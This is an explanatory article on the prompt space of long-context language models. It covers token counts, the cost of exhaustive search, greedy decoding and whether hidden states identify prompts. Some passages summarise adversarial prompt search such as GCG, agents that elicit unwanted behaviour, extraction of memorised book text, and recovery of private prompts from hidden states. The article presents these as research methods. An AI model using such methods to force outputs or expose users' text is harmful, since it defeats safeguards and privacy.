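# The input space of long-context language models, and whether search can find a prompt that produces a chosen output

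## Tokens, context windows and the search for a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. The text someone gives it is called the prompt. Most people write a prompt and see what the model produces. One can also work backwards from a chosen output, searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it. This search can fail because no such prompt exists, or because finding one would take more computing than is practical.

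Whether some prompt can produce a chosen output matters for security because anyone who supplies text to a model can choose any possible prompt. That includes strangers who write web pages or emails that a model reads on someone's behalf. Developers can test only a small fraction of the possible prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), who train language models to search for prompts that bring out unwanted behavior in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, write of a "near-infinite space of possible inputs". The question matters less to ordinary users, but they still have an interest in it because a better prompt than the one they are using may exist. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treat prompting as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems, and note that the wording around a question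 has a large effect on how well a model answers it.

### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, fixed pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The unusual word "tiktoken", the name of OpenAI's tokenizer, breaks into three pieces, while the common words stay whole. The spaces before "is" and "great" are part of those tokens.

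Small differences in typing can change what the model receives. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can each have a different representation. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) explains that the tokenizer splits a string with no token of its own into smaller pieces, down to single letters if necessary. Misspellings and runs of random characters are therefore valid input, just as sentences are.

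A model's vocabulary, V, is the set of all tokens it can read and write. V also stands for the number of tokens in that set. For Llama 1, an older family of models from Meta, V is 32,000, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026).

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a window of a million tokens for both models. That is about 750,000 English words, by OpenAI's rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of a word. The prompt cannot always fill the window, because the output also takes up room, including any reasoning tokens the model generates before its visible answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most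 922,000 can be input and at most 128,000 output. The number of different prompts that fit in such a window has millions of digits.

### Next-token probabilities and greedy decoding

For any sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for each of the V tokens as the next one. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the longer sequence. This goes on until the pick is a special stop token or the output hits a length limit. The probability of a whole output y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₘ, is therefore a product:

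P(y | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | prompt, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks the next token. The model gives each token a score s, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. Raising T makes the probabilities more even. Lowering it shifts probability toward the tokens with higher scores, and as T approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets all of it. In this limit, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has one output. Bhargava and colleagues use greedy decoding because it removes chance from the problem.

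*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that few people use greedy decoding outside research, and Anthropic's guide tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests. Even where the setting is available, the same prompt doesn't always produce the same output at temperature zero, although mathematically it should. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because a server handles many users' requests together, and the number it handles at once changes the order in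 which it adds rounded numbers. This can change the result slightly, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. After He rewrote the routines to keep the order the same, all 1,000 responses were identical.

### The search problem

A prompt search starts with a model, a fixed text x₀ that the searcher cannot change (it may be empty), a target output y and a length limit L. The searcher looks for a sequence u of at most L tokens such that the model, given u together with x₀, outputs y under greedy decoding. If such a u exists, y is a reachable output for that x₀ and L.

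Bhargava and colleagues place u before the fixed text, as a developer puts instructions before a user's message. In *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents write new search algorithms, u comes at the end of a longer input. Bhargava and colleagues also forbid the searcher from cheating by writing y directly where the model's answer belongs. This wouldn't work with Claude Fable 5.2 anyway, because Anthropic's service returns an error when a developer tries to write the beginning of the model's reply.

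Checking whether the greedy output equals y gives a yes or a no, and for almost every u the result is no. That is very little to steer by. Searchers therefore use a finer measure, the token-forcing loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target after the prompt:

loss(u) = −[ln P(y₁ | u, x₀) + ln P(y₂ | u, x₀, y₁) + … + ln P(yₘ | u, x₀, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target. Each term assumes the earlier target tokens are already in place, even if the model would have produced different ones. The loss is therefore quick to compute, because a single pass of the model over the prompt and the target gives every probability in the formula without generating any text.

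Suppose the target is the two tokens "Good" and " morning". With invented probabilities, three prompts might come out like this:

| Prompt | P("Good") | P(" morning" after "Good") | Product | Loss | Greedy output matches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.33 | Yes |
| B | 0.45, behind "Hello" at 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.441 | 0.82 | No |
| C | 0.30, ahead of all others | 0.40, ahead of all others | 0.12 | 2.12 | Yes |

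For prompt A the sum is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. Prompt B has a much lower loss than prompt C but still fails, because greedy decoding starts with "Hello" and never gets to the near-certain " morning". The loss is therefore an imperfect stand-in for success, although a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) does guarantee that greedy decoding produces the target. The whole target then has a probability above one half, so each factor in the product is also above one half, and no other token can be more likely at any step. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, also treat the loss as a surrogate for accuracy. They count the stop token as part of the target, so the model has to end where the target ends. The formula in *Claudini* covers only the target tokens, so the model may continue after them.

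### Three kinds of target

The searches described so far target one exact string, which Li and colleagues call string elicitation. They distinguish this from rubric-based elicitation, where the target is any response that fits a description. In one of their examples, the question is why veins appear blue and the target answer is "due to deoxygenated blood". A response succeeds to the degree that a second model, acting as judge, finds that answer in it, whatever the wording.

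The target can also be good average performance on a task. Yu and colleagues define a task as a finite set of queries with their correct answers. The same prompt goes in front of every query, and it succeeds if the average loss over all the query-answer pairs is below a chosen threshold. For example, someone writing instructions for sorting customer complaints would be happy with a prompt that gets 95 complaints in 100 right.

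An exact string is the strictest of these targets because a near miss does not count. Any prompt that yields the string also yields a member of every class that contains it, but a prompt that yields a member of such a class may not yield the string. These classes can be very large. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for a passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than 10¹² sequences differ from the passage in at most two tokens, and a search for the exact passage accepts only one of them. A task is forgiving in another way, since good results on some queries can make up for bad results on others, though a single prompt must serve them all.

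Above temperature zero, the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. The exponential in the temperature formula is never zero, so every prompt gives every output some probability, unless the software discards the less likely tokens before it picks one. The claim that some prompt reaches y therefore has to become the claim that some prompt produces y with probability at least p.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable sequence. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, 50 tokens of a text from its training data and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the text. Every later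 token of the true passage was the most probable one, given the correct tokens before it. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the whole passage with probability 16.2%, and the model gave that passage a higher probability than the greedy output.

Repeated tries also help a thief who can check a credit card number by other means, because only one try has to succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 16.2%, six tries give about a 65% chance of success, and 17 tries give 95%.

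Cooper and colleagues describe a case in which all these definitions give different results. They gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a slightly altered continuation, so the prompt failed by the exact-string standard. With sampling, the exact text appeared with probability 0.1431, or about one time in seven. Also counting two continuations that nearly match it raised the probability to 0.3579. The model and prompt were the same throughout, so a claim that an output is "reachable" means little unless it specifies the decoding method and what counts as a match.

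### A prompt that exists and a prompt that someone can find

A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings. An owner who has forgotten the combination still knows that one of them opens the lock, because the factory built it that way, and can find it by the tedious method of trying them all. A lock with forty dials is also guaranteed to have a setting that opens it, but a machine that tried a billion settings a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

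Checking a candidate prompt is easy, as it is with the forty-dial lock. Li and colleagues call going from prompt to output the forward problem and going from output to prompt the backward problem, which is harder. Yu and colleagues separately define the problem of deciding whether a prompt of limited length and loss exists and the problem of producing the prompt with the lowest loss.

Sometimes an argument can show that a suitable prompt exists without any search. In one *Claudini* experiment, each target was ten random tokens and each prompt was 15 tokens long. The paper treats the task as achievable because a prompt of that length has room for an instruction to repeat the target. Of the AI agents set to work on it, however, only the one running GPT-5.5 arrived at that strategy. A successful search also proves that a prompt exists, but only for that one target, so Bhargava and colleagues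 present their experiments as a lower bound on the set of reachable outputs.

The token-forcing loss can show that a prompt is getting closer to producing the chosen output before it succeeds, which lets a searcher improve the prompt step by step. How much of this feedback the searcher gets depends on access. With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and can compute gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if the input changed a little. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the best-known method of this type, uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps and keeps the best one it tests. With black-box access, the searcher has only the model's outputs to learn from.

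White-box access also lets the searcher use soft prompts. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A hard prompt consists of actual tokens, so each position can hold only one of V vectors. In a soft prompt, the searcher sets the vectors freely, whether or not they correspond to any token. Soft prompts are easier to search for because the searcher can follow the gradient in small steps instead of jumping from token to token. They can also produce any output that a hard prompt can, since every hard prompt is also a list of vectors. But a soft prompt cannot be typed into a chat window, and finding one that produces the target does not prove that any sequence of real tokens would.

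## How many possible prompts there are

A hard prompt of one token can be any of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by V, so there are V^L prompts of exactly L tokens. *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of its search space this way. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) uses the same formula to count V^s inputs of s tokens and V^t continuations of t tokens.

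Adding the shorter prompts hardly changes the total. With digits in place of tokens, V is 10 and there are 1,000 strings of length three. The 100 strings of length two, the ten of length one and the empty string bring the total to 1,111. In general,

1 + V + V² + … + V^L = (V^(L+1) − 1)/(V − 1) ≈ V^L × V/(V − 1)

The factor V/(V − 1) is 10/9 for digits and 1.000005 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. With that vocabulary, only about one in 200,000 of the prompts that fit in a context window is shorter than the window.

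With V = 200,000 and L = 1,000,000, the count is

200,000^1,000,000 = 2^1,000,000 × 10^5,000,000 ≈ 10^5,301,030

The number of possible million-token prompts would fill almost 1,800 pages at 3,000 digits a page. Choosing each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits, so specifying one prompt takes 17.6 million bits. That is 2.2 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo. Even at 16 tokens, or about a dozen English words, there are nearly 10⁸⁵ possible prompts, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

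### Context windows and vocabularies in late 2026

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of a million tokens for all four of its latest models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared by input, thinking and output, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026). Models that people can download and run themselves tend to have shorter windows. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* (2026) lists 262,144 tokens for one such model.

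Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a vocabulary size next to its context windows. Fort puts typical vocabularies between 10,000 and several hundred thousand tokens, and uses one of about 50,000 in experiments. The number of possible prompts has about L × log₁₀ V digits, so V has a fairly small effect on the number of digits. Going from 50,000 tokens to 200,000 adds only 0.6 of a digit per prompt token, while doubling the length of the prompt doubles the number of digits.

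| Model | Tokens | Digits in the count if V = 50,000 | Digits in the count if V = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (input limit) | 922,000 | 4.33 million | 4.89 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 4.70 million | 5.30 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 4.93 million | 5.56 million |
| Gemma 4 26B | 262,144 | 1.23 million | 1.39 million |

Except for GPT-6 Astra, these figures assume that the prompt fills the whole context window, leaving no room for an answer. Every 10,000 tokens reserved for an answer would take about 53,000 digits off the last column.

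How much text fits in a million tokens depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts it at roughly 555,000 words, or 2.5 million characters, for the tokenizer the company introduced with Claude Opus 4.7. For earlier Claude models, it is about 750,000 words, in line with OpenAI's rule of thumb.

### Where exhaustive search stops

An exhaustive search tries every prompt up to some length, so if it fails, no prompt within that length produces the chosen output. A search that stops early can fail even when such a prompt exists.

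For each new token, a model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Prompts with the same beginning can share the work on it. After processing "red" once, the software can go on to "red car" and "red hat" without starting over. Each prompt then requires processing only its last token, so the whole search takes about V^L × 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The figures in the table are for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause.

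| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 200,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 days |
| 3 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3,500 years |
| 4 tokens | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 710 million years |

The computation used to train large models roughly indicates how much large companies can do. OpenAI reported about 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Trying all two-token prompts on the small model would take less than a five-hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Trying all three-token prompts would take about three times the computation used for the Llama model, which is a lot but possible. Trying all four-token prompts would take nearly 600,000 times as much as the Llama model, so even a company that could do a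 hundred times as much computation as Meta used would be able to try less than one five-thousandth of them.

These figures cover generating only the first token of each output. That is enough to discard most prompts, since a wrong first token rules out an exact match, but checking the remaining prompts takes more computation.

Someone who can only send requests to a company's server runs out of money sooner. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If its vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and each request produces one token of output, trying all two-token prompts would cost $2.8 million, and trying all three-token prompts would cost $640 billion. At the highest standard rate limit, 15,000 requests a minute, trying all the two-token prompts would take about five years. Submitting a single prompt of 922,000 tokens costs about $18, because OpenAI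 doubles the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

A smaller vocabulary lets exhaustive search go further. To find which tokens to keep, Zhou and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary, by itself, before 16 labelled examples and measured how much the model's score changed. They used Flan-T5, a small Google model, and a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. About 1% of the tokens had most of the influence, while the great majority made little difference or made the answers worse. Keeping only the top 1% cuts the number of five-token prompts by a factor of 100⁵, or 10¹⁰.

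In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept 200 tokens, which leaves 3.2 × 10¹¹ prompts of five tokens. Trying them all on the 7-billion-parameter model would take 4.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 52 days on the same chip. A failed search of this reduced set is only weak evidence that no five-token prompt works, because a token that does nothing alone may still be useful next to another. Zhou and colleagues also found that combining the most influential tokens does not necessarily give the best prompt.

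### Prompts that someone can type

The count V^L includes many token sequences that nobody can enter in a chat window, because the tokenizer splits their text into different tokens. For example, the four tokens "t", "i", "k" and "token" spell "tiktoken", but OpenAI's tokenizer always splits the typed word into three. Someone who runs the model directly can input such sequences, so their search may find a prompt that fails when its text is typed.

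There are still very many typable prompts. Many tokenizers split text at spaces before they look for tokens, so a token that consists of a whole word and the space before it stays the same when the text is tokenized again, whatever words surround it. With 50,000 such tokens in the vocabulary, there are at least 50,000^L typable prompts of length L. For a million tokens, that is about 10^4,698,970. These strings of words make up only one in 10^602,060 of all token sequences of that length, but the number of them has just 11% fewer digits than the number of all sequences.

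The same thing happens with other restrictions. If a rule leaves b usable choices per token on average, b^L prompts remain. A stricter rule lowers b, but the number of prompts still grows exponentially with L unless b falls to one.

### Grammatical prompts

Most strings of words are gibberish, but one can estimate how many are ordinary English from how predictable English is. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter. From their guesses he estimated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. This quantity, called entropy, is the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to determine the next letter, given all the text before it. If each letter carries H bits on average, there are about 2^(Hn) typical texts of n letters.

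At Anthropic's figure of 2.5 characters per token, Shannon's range is 1.5 to 3.25 bits per token, compared with 17.6 bits if each token were chosen freely from 200,000. This is equivalent to about three to ten equally likely choices for each token. A million tokens of ordinary English could therefore be any of about 10^450,000 to 10^980,000 texts. The estimate is rough, since Shannon left out punctuation and capitals and Anthropic's average may cover other kinds of text.

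Grammar allows many more prompts than people would plausibly write. "The cat saw the dog." is about six tokens long. With 1,000 nouns to choose from in each of the two noun positions and 1,000 verbs, this pattern gives 10⁹ sentences, most of them nonsensical, such as "The teapot married the invoice." A million tokens can hold about 166,000 such sentences, so this one pattern gives about 10^1,500,000 grammatical prompts.

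### Prompts that differ in meaning

Many grammatical prompts ask for the same thing in different words, so the number of different requests is smaller, but it also grows exponentially with prompt length. For example, a prompt could report on the rooms of an enormous hotel, with one short sentence per room saying whether it is occupied or empty. At ten tokens per sentence, a million tokens cover 100,000 rooms. There are 2^100,000 such reports, or about 10^30,103, and any two of them disagree about at least one room, so no two are paraphrases in the ordinary sense.

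This gives a minimum. There is no agreed figure for the actual number, because people disagree about when two prompts have the same meaning. If human readers decide, small changes that they accept one at a time can add up to a different meaning. For example, "a few" is close to "several" and "several" is close to "many", but "a few" and "many" are plainly different. A series of prompts linked by such steps has no natural dividing point, so there are no separate groups to count.

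One could instead treat two prompts as equivalent if a model gives the same greedy output for both. This puts each prompt in exactly one group, but the groups depend on the model, and a paraphrase that moves one comma in the output would count as having a new meaning. Requiring the model's internal state to be the same after both prompts would be stricter still, and whether different prompts ever produce the same state is a separate question.

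A count could also include only the differences between prompts that matter for a particular task. *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to analyzing the size of the prompt space for a given task. It describes a prompt as a selector that determines which information a model extracts from its internal state as it reasons in steps. On this view, two wordings that lead to the same selection would be interchangeable. The paper's search for the best prompts improved results on reasoning tasks by more than 50%, so the selection matters in practice. But a count made this way holds for only one task, since two prompts that are equivalent for adding up a bill may not be equivalent for translating it.

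### Images, audio and soft prompts

Current models also accept images, which greatly increase the number of possible prompts. Fort's example is a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. If each value can take 256 levels, there are 256^150,528 such pictures, or about 10^362,500. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives a limit of 600 images or PDF pages per request. Some models also accept sound, including three sizes of Gemma 4, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. A recording is also a long list of numbers, so the possibilities multiply in the same way.

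Soft prompts have more possibilities per position than hard ones. Fort takes as a typical case a vector of 512 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, which makes 8,192 bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds only about 16 bits. As Fort notes, this count probably overstates the range of useful choices, because a trained model may not use all 16 bits of every number.

### Why the size alone settles little

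Soft prompts are easier to search for than hard prompts even though there are far more of them, so a large space does not by itself make a search hard. A large space also does not guarantee that a suitable prompt exists. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10⁵³ possible outputs of ten tokens and, on average, more than 10^5,300,000 prompts of a million tokens for each output. But this average does not show that every output has a prompt, because a program that answered "No" to everything would have the same average and produce only one output.

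The average number of tries a random search needs depends on the share of prompts that work. If one prompt in a million works, the search needs a million tries on average, whether there are 10¹⁰ prompts or 10^5,301,030. The number of working prompts can therefore be very misleading. If 10^5,000,000 different million-token prompts produced the target output, they would still be only one in 10^301,030 of all prompts of that length, and a random search would almost certainly never find one.

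A search can do much better than random draws if a partly correct prompt scores higher than a wrong one. The lock with forty dials has 10⁴⁰ settings, but if each dial clicked at its correct digit, the owner could open it in at most 400 tries, ten per dial. Similarly, one method that Zhou and colleagues tested tries each of the 200 tokens they kept as the first token of the prompt, fixes the best one, then tries all 200 as the second token, and so on. Choosing five tokens this way takes 1,000 tests, while testing every combination would take 3.2 × 10¹¹.

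Tokens can't be chosen independently, because the best first token may be a poor choice once the others are in place. An exhaustive search would still find the best prompt, but a search that fixes one token at a time can miss it. Even so, shrinking the vocabulary first can make simple methods competitive. Zhou and colleagues report that their approach outperformed RLPrompt, an earlier and more complicated method based on trial-and-error learning, while using 2.8% of its running time.

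## Whether a model tells different prompts apart

Counting V^L prompts treats any two token sequences as different inputs, even if they differ in only one token out of a million. If a model turned many of those sequences into the same internal numbers, it would effectively have far fewer distinct inputs.

A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, processes a prompt in layers. At each layer it computes a vector, called the hidden state, for every token position. This state depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's state at the last position, so the prompt affects the first output token only through that vector.

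Some steps in a model's computation lose information when taken alone. For example, normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) come out practically the same. One might therefore expect some prompts to end up with identical final states.

### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, all prompts that fit in the context window have different final states in an idealized transformer that computes with real numbers. Such a mapping from prompts to states is called injective. The result holds when the weights start as random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and then change through any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training method.

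The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r is the final state, so the prompts collide exactly when h(θ) is zero. A transformer combines smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, which makes h real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume. For example, with a single weight w, h might be (w² − 4)², which is zero only when w is 2 or −2. A random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling either number.

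One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that pass this token's vector straight through to the end. If the first difference comes earlier, they choose weights that make the last position copy information from the position where it occurs. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

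The probability of a collision stays at zero during training. The proof shows that a gradient step can't map a region of weight space that has volume to a set with zero volume.

Someone can still deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same vector. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer and notes that it does not cover some common training practices, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between two states, so different states could still be extremely close.

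### Tests on real models

To see how close the states come, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and a collection of Python code. They compared every pair, about 5 billion in all, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none. The smallest distances for four of the models were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
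|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The separation increases from layer to layer at least partly because the vectors get longer. When von Strauss corrected for length in similar tests, the separation stayed roughly constant across layers.

In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose final states were closest to another prompt's, and added each token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions. But a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ pairs of three-token prompts alone, so the tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. They also provide little evidence about strange prompts, since most of the text came from ordinary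 documents and code.

### What a state of 16-bit numbers can hold

Computers round numbers, and this makes collisions unavoidable for long prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits, which allows at most 2^65,536 different states, or about 10^19,728. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries 17.6 bits, so the prompts outnumber the states once the length exceeds

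65,536 / 17.61 ≈ 3,722 tokens.

Some prompts of that length must then share a final state, just as two of any 13 people must share a birth month. At a million tokens, the number of prompts has 5.3 million digits, while the number of possible final states has at most 19,729 digits. On average, at least 10^5,281,301 prompts therefore share each possible state and can't be told apart by that state alone.

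This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a real number has unlimited digits. One could give each token a six-digit code and write the prompt's codes in order after a decimal point. Two prompts that differ only in their millionth token would then be different real numbers, but they would differ only around the six-millionth decimal place, and a computer that rounds to 16 bits would store them as the same number.

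The calculation proves that colliding prompts exist but doesn't identify any. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes where to look for them. It compares a long sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. If information about position fades with distance, the two final states get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. A transformer combines information from different positions by weighted averaging, and adding one more "1" after a thousand of them barely changes an average. In Gemma 7B, the difference between two such strings of ones was close to the rounding error at a length of only about 50. The difference shrank more slowly with random digits instead of ones, and in a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

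Nikolaou and colleagues found no such trend in GPT-2 Small, where the smallest distance rose over short lengths and then leveled off. Their prompts came from different texts, so they differed in many places. Von Strauss instead divided the distance between two states by the number of differing tokens. For the hardest pairs, this ratio tended to fall as prompts got longer, especially in larger models. A lemma by Yu and colleagues fits this pattern: when two prompts share a long text and end in the same token, the gap between their final states shrinks in proportion to the length of the shared text.

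Von Strauss also tested coarser rounding on prompts taken from up to 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at the usual 16 bits per number or after rounding the states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers, even though 4,096 numbers of 4 bits each allow 2^16,384 states, far more than the number of prompts tested. The collisions came from von Strauss's rounding method, which used the largest number in a layer to set the step size for the whole layer, so smaller differences disappeared.

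Rounding cannot cause such collisions if the step size is below m/√d, where m is the distance between the closest two states and d is how many numbers each state contains. With 4,096 numbers, the limit is m/64. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested quantized models and found no collisions, but they rounded the weights and left the states at higher precision, so their result doesn't conflict with the 1,713 pairs.

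Two prompts that share a final state can still produce different outputs. The first output token has the same probabilities after both prompts, but to compute the second, the model also uses vectors it stored for every earlier position. If it stores a full state for each position, it adds 65,536 bits of storage per token, while identifying the token takes only 17.6 bits, so the storage is sufficient however long the prompt is. A model can therefore register far more prompts than its final state can hold. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that limited precision also restricts how many outputs the model can produce.

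### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

If different prompts leave different states, someone who has the states should be able to work out the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm named SIPIT. It needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer, and works as follows:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. Add a candidate token to the prefix and compute the hidden state at the new position.
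3. If the result matches the observed state within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another candidate.
4. Stop when every position has a token.

Each position takes at most V trials, where V is the vocabulary size, so recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials. An exhaustive search would have to try V^T prompts. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 200,000, recovery one position at a time takes at most 4 million trials, while an exhaustive search takes 10¹⁰⁶. On the 7-billion-parameter model and single chip used in the earlier estimates, recovering a 1,000-token prompt would take at most about 47 minutes.

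SIPIT uses each hidden state to confirm a single token. Later tokens cannot change an earlier state, so SIPIT never has to revisit a position once it has found the right token.

SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them made up of random tokens. It recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

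Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used gradients differently on GPT-2 Small. For each position, they adjusted a vector that didn't have to match any token's until it produced nearly the observed state, then tested the tokens with the closest vectors. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps. When both methods were tested on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

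Most of the errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma. Their vectors lie close together, so a small inaccuracy leads to the wrong token. Names and digits were easier to recover, so hidden states can't be relied on to conceal personal details. A wrong token is also detectable, because the state it produces doesn't match the observed one.

Adding noise to a model's hidden states can prevent text from being recovered from them, but it also makes the states less useful for prediction. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of GPT-2 text passages from noise-free sequences of states and none after adding one type of noise. None of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested gave even moderate privacy while leaving the states moderately useful for prediction.

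Recovering the prompt from the final state alone is also much harder. The theorem implies that this state identifies the prompt in an idealized model, but without the earlier states, a search can't confirm the tokens one by one. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a less exact method, which trains a second model on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and states to write a prompt with roughly the same meaning as the original.

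### Recovering a prompt and finding one that works

SIPIT starts from the internal states that an existing prompt produced, so a solution certainly exists. A person looking for a prompt that produces a chosen output has no such states. They could choose states that would give that output and use SIPIT to look for a matching prompt, but this would almost certainly fail, because prompts reach only scattered points in the space of possible states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a typical fixed vector to a model's states almost surely gives states that no prompt produces. In three small models, SIPIT recovered the prompts from unaltered states, but after the researchers added such a vector, it found no match even for the first token.

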